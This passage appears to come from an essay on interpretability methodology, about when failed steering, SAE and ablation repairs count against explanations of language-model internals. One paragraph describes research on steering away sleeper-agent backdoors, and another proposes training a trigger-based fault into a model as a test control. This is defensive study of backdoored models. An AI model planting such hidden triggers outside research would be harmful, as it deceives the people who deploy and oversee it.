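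In an ordinary model, we can't be as certain where facts are stored, so an explanation that names a location should be tested against an alternative. Researchers could delete the same set of facts from two copies of the model, editing the MLPs that the explanation names in one copy and neighbouring MLPs in the other. Both edits should involve the same number of weights and score equally well on the original questions. Researchers would then measure how much retraining each copy needs before the facts return. Guo and colleagues used random MLPs as a control, but these are scattered through the whole network, so they can't show whether the named layers are special or whether any MLPs at about that depth would work as well.

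## What does a failed repair show?

If an explanation implies that a change will remove a fault, and the fault remains after the attempted repair, then the explanation or at least one of the researchers' other assumptions must be false. They also assumed that their tool made the change they intended, that the change was strong enough and in the right place, and that no other part of the model would undo it.

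A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but not which one. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied because of a planet that astronomers hadn't yet discovered. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another new planet, but the error was in Newton's laws.

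How much a failed repair counts against an explanation depends on how often the repair would work if the explanation were true. Suppose a repair would work 90% of the time under a true explanation and 5% of the time under a false one. Failure then multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by 10/95, which lowers a probability of 20% to about 3%. If a less reliable tool would work only 30% of the time under a true explanation, and still 5% under a false one, failure multiplies the odds by 70/95 and lowers the 20% only to about 16%. Success with that tool would still multiply the odds by six, so an experiment can be informative if it succeeds even when its failure would tell us little.

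### Missed hazards in patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested several repairs on a medical task. They used 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Doctors judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that 256 were benign. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct flagged only 65 of the hazards. Yet a linear probe on its layer-23 states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, meaning that it ranked a hazardous case above a benign one 98.2% of the time. The researchers concluded that the model had the knowledge but often failed to act on it, and tried four ways of making it act:

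- **Concept steering** used another model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts. The researchers set 20 hazard-related concepts to chosen values.
- **SAE steering** clamped the 20 features most associated with hazards, at layer 14 of Qwen, to their average strength in the hazards it had caught.
- **Activation patching**, despite its name, added a vector at layer 22. The vector pointed from the average state on missed hazards to the average state on caught ones.
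- **Vector steering** added the same kind of difference at layer 23.

| Method and strength | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| SAE features, both strengths | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Activation patching, 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | not reported |
| Activation patching, 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
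| Vector steering, 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
| Vector steering, 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

The first row covers only the cases that a doctor wrote for the study. The repairs worked poorly. Even the best one left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected, and the comparison doesn't show whether it also made the model raise more false alarms on benign cases. The failures are much weaker evidence against the explanations behind the repairs than against the repairs themselves, for a different reason in each case.

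The concept-steering results look like what we would see if the model had answered each case again at random. Steerling originally caught 47 of these 132 hazards, or 36%. If each case got a new answer with a 36% chance of a catch, about 30 misses would become catches and about 30 catches would become misses. Suppressing random concepts turned 26 misses into catches and 29 catches into misses. The hazard concepts were also about as active in missed hazards as in caught ones, with average activations of 0.051 and 0.053, so anyone who blamed the misses on inactive hazard concepts could have dropped that explanation before intervening.

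The SAE was poor. It had 16,384 features, but Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 activations from the same 400 cases, fewer than four per feature. About 1,455 features were active on an average token, which is far from sparse. Nearly a quarter of the features were significantly associated with hazards, so the SAE had hardly isolated the concept of a hazard.

But even a poor SAE should have changed some answers. The method replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which is seldom exact. Adding a random vector at strength 1 changed 14 answers, yet clamping SAE features changed no answers, whether the features were chosen or random. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but it is at least as likely that the edit never reached the model. They could check by clamping the features to a hundred times their usual strength, which should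 turn the text into nonsense if the edit is reaching the model.

The last two methods are nearly the same, applied at neighbouring layers, and their results depended heavily on strength. At strength 1, vector steering did no better than a random direction. At strength 5, it fixed ten more cases than it broke, while a random direction broke six more than it fixed. The best result came at strength 10, the highest tested, but the researchers ran out of computing time for the random control at that strength. An experimenter who stopped at strength 1 would have concluded that the direction had nothing to do with flagging hazards, which is probably false.

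Many of the errors may not have been errors either. Basu and colleagues used a keyword list to judge whether an answer flagged a hazard. The list matched "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined list, Qwen missed 39 hazards instead of 79 and caught 105. Basu and colleagues say the original list doesn't bias the comparison because they applied it equally before and after steering. But they also used it to sort the cases from which they computed the vector. If half of the "missed" hazards differed from the caught ones mainly in wording, the vector partly points towards particular wording.

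### What a probe reads and what a model uses

Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions, but they subtract two different measures, the share of hazards caught (45.1%) from an AUROC (98.2%). Treated as a ranking, the model's own answers have an AUROC of about 65%, so the gap is about 33 points when both are measured by AUROC.

The probe's score may also be weak evidence of medical knowledge. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell doctor-written cases from real messages would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The probe did better than that, so it must have used something else too. But it already scored 0.964 at the earliest layer, where the model has done very little computation, so most of what the probe detects is close to the surface of the text.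 Hazardous and benign messages contain different words, however the model interprets them.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that researchers learn little from what they find in a model's internal states until they compare it with something known to lack the property. Here, a good baseline would be a classifier that uses only word counts, tested on the doctor-written cases alone. If it did as well as the probe, we would have no reason to say that the model "knows" which patients are in danger.

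A model can also compute something without using it. A probe on h₁, the disconnected neuron in the three-neuron network, would read the input perfectly, and the probes in AxBench likewise detected concepts well but steered badly. Failure to steer along a probe's direction is evidence that the model doesn't use that direction for the behaviour in question, but hardly evidence that the information is absent.

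The triage study doesn't establish even the first of these. Its steering vector came from the difference between caught and missed hazards, and had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 (an angle of 60 degrees) with the direction from benign to hazardous cases. None of the repairs pushed the model along the direction the probe had found.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering along a probe's direction. Anthropic had earlier reported that simple probes can catch "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the six questions in that work, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking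 them.

The probe's failure is more informative than the SAE's, because steering had more effect on the backdoor when the researchers used a direction built from the trigger. That direction is little use to someone who has downloaded a suspicious model and doesn't know the trigger, but it shows that steering can affect these backdoors. The problem is therefore more likely to be the probe's direction than steering itself. The failure is evidence against the idea that the probe's direction controls the backdoor, but it leaves open whether a probe can detect one.

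### The wrong label or the wrong strength

Some failures point to a specific cause. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated Anthropic's feature-steering experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and reproduced the basic results. For example, strengthening a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita".

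Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff". It was active on "coffin", and when the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. Steering had the effect that the feature's activity implied, so the error was in the label. Someone who trusted the label would call this a failed intervention, since suppressing references to coffee shouldn't affect a sentence about a funeral.

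In other cases the cause of the failure is less clear. Steering with a feature labelled as tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and the model named tennis only at strength 2. Ronge and colleagues can't say whether the label was inadequate or the steering was imprecise. For a feature that mixed hazardous exposure with exposure in photography, they list three possible explanations: the feature combines several concepts, its description is wrong, or the steering failed. They also found that steering tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and have little effect in late layers, so it could fail in either even if the label was correct. These are selected examples, often with a single prompt each, so they don't show how common such failures are.

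The obvious response to the tennis feature is to try several strengths. That makes a true explanation less likely to fail the test, but it also gives a false one more chances to pass. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) presents a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so the effects of ordinary features may vary less with strength. Still, researchers who search for a working strength should choose it on one set of cases and report the result on another.

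### When other parts compensate

A correct explanation can also fail an ablation test because the rest of the model compensates for the ablated part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

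Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens and was sometimes so large that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

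Part of this reaction comes from rescaling. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so after the division, whatever remains is larger than it would have been with the head in place. If the right answer has a logit of 15 and rescaling boosts the stream by 2%, the logit rises by 0.3, as much as the entire self-repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

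The circuit for the sentence about Mary and John has the best-documented backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main heads that copy "Mary" to the output. The model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28 because eight other heads took over. Judged by this test alone, the claim that the three heads produce the answer would therefore look false. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

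"Something else must have compensated" could excuse any failure, so Gong and colleagues' main contribution is a way to check it. They score every other head by

effect of removing it after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model.

Backups should score high, because they matter only once the main heads are missing. The score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, this figure fell to 40%, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the main heads. The researchers then removed the main heads and held the highest-scoring heads at their original outputs so they couldn't react. The model's preference for the right name dropped sharply, as it should if the main heads normally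 produce it.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that other components take over when one is removed. Suppose that a head adds 1 to the right answer's score and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. It looks as if the model had repaired the other 0.7, even though no component has taken over the head's work.

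To separate the two accounts, they weakened a signal by degrees in four chat models that were judging whether statements were true. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then jump. A counterweight should change steadily, following

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is the later part's contribution to the verdict and λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 in the normal model to 0 with no signal and −1 with the signal for the opposite verdict. The slope γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the range. Ahmad and colleagues had picked parts that write words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

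This difference affects how to interpret a weak ablation result. If a backup takes over, the result understates how much the unmodified model relies on the head. If a counterweight relaxes, the result correctly measures the net effect of the head and its counterweight, but still understates what the head itself writes. Counterweights might also resist a repair that adds a signal, because they would push back harder as the signal grew. Ahmad and colleagues only weakened or reversed signals, so they didn't test this.

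### When failure counts against an explanation

Matched controls help researchers interpret a successful repair, but to interpret a failed one they also need a positive control, which estimates how often the repair would work if the explanation were true. They can train a fault with a known cause into a copy of the model, for example by teaching it to ignore hazards whenever a message mentions a weekend, and then use the same tool on that cause. Failure to repair a natural fault is strong evidence against the explanation if the tool repairs nine in ten planted faults, but weak evidence if it repairs only three in ten. Planted faults may be simpler than natural ones, so the estimate is likely to be too high.

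Even with a good tool, a failure counts heavily only under some further conditions:

- The explanation implied that this change would work, and the researchers said so in advance. A claim that information is present implies nothing about steering.
- They confirmed that the edit reached the model and moved the intended activations by the intended amount.
- They tried a range of strengths that includes the values seen when the model behaves correctly.
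- They looked for backups and held them fixed.
- The cases they failed to correct were real errors.

An edit with a strong but wrong effect needs less checking for technical faults than an edit with no effect. In Casper's parable, Alice's change to the image classifier made it label gorillas as humans. Her edit had clearly reached the part of the model that decides between the two labels, so a broken tool couldn't explain the result, which counted against her account of what that part did. Zero changes in 144 answers, by contrast, could result from either a false explanation or a faulty script.

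A fair test for the triage model would start with the 39 hazards that Qwen missed under the refined keyword list. Researchers would set the probe's direction to the values it takes in hazards the model catches, and train a vector at the same layer to make the model flag hazards. They would test both repairs on cases they hadn't used to build them. Suppose the trained vector corrected most of the misses and left benign cases alone, while setting the probe's direction corrected no more than setting random directions did, even with any backups held fixed. It would then be hard to argue that Qwen misses these hazards because the signal the probe reads is too weak.
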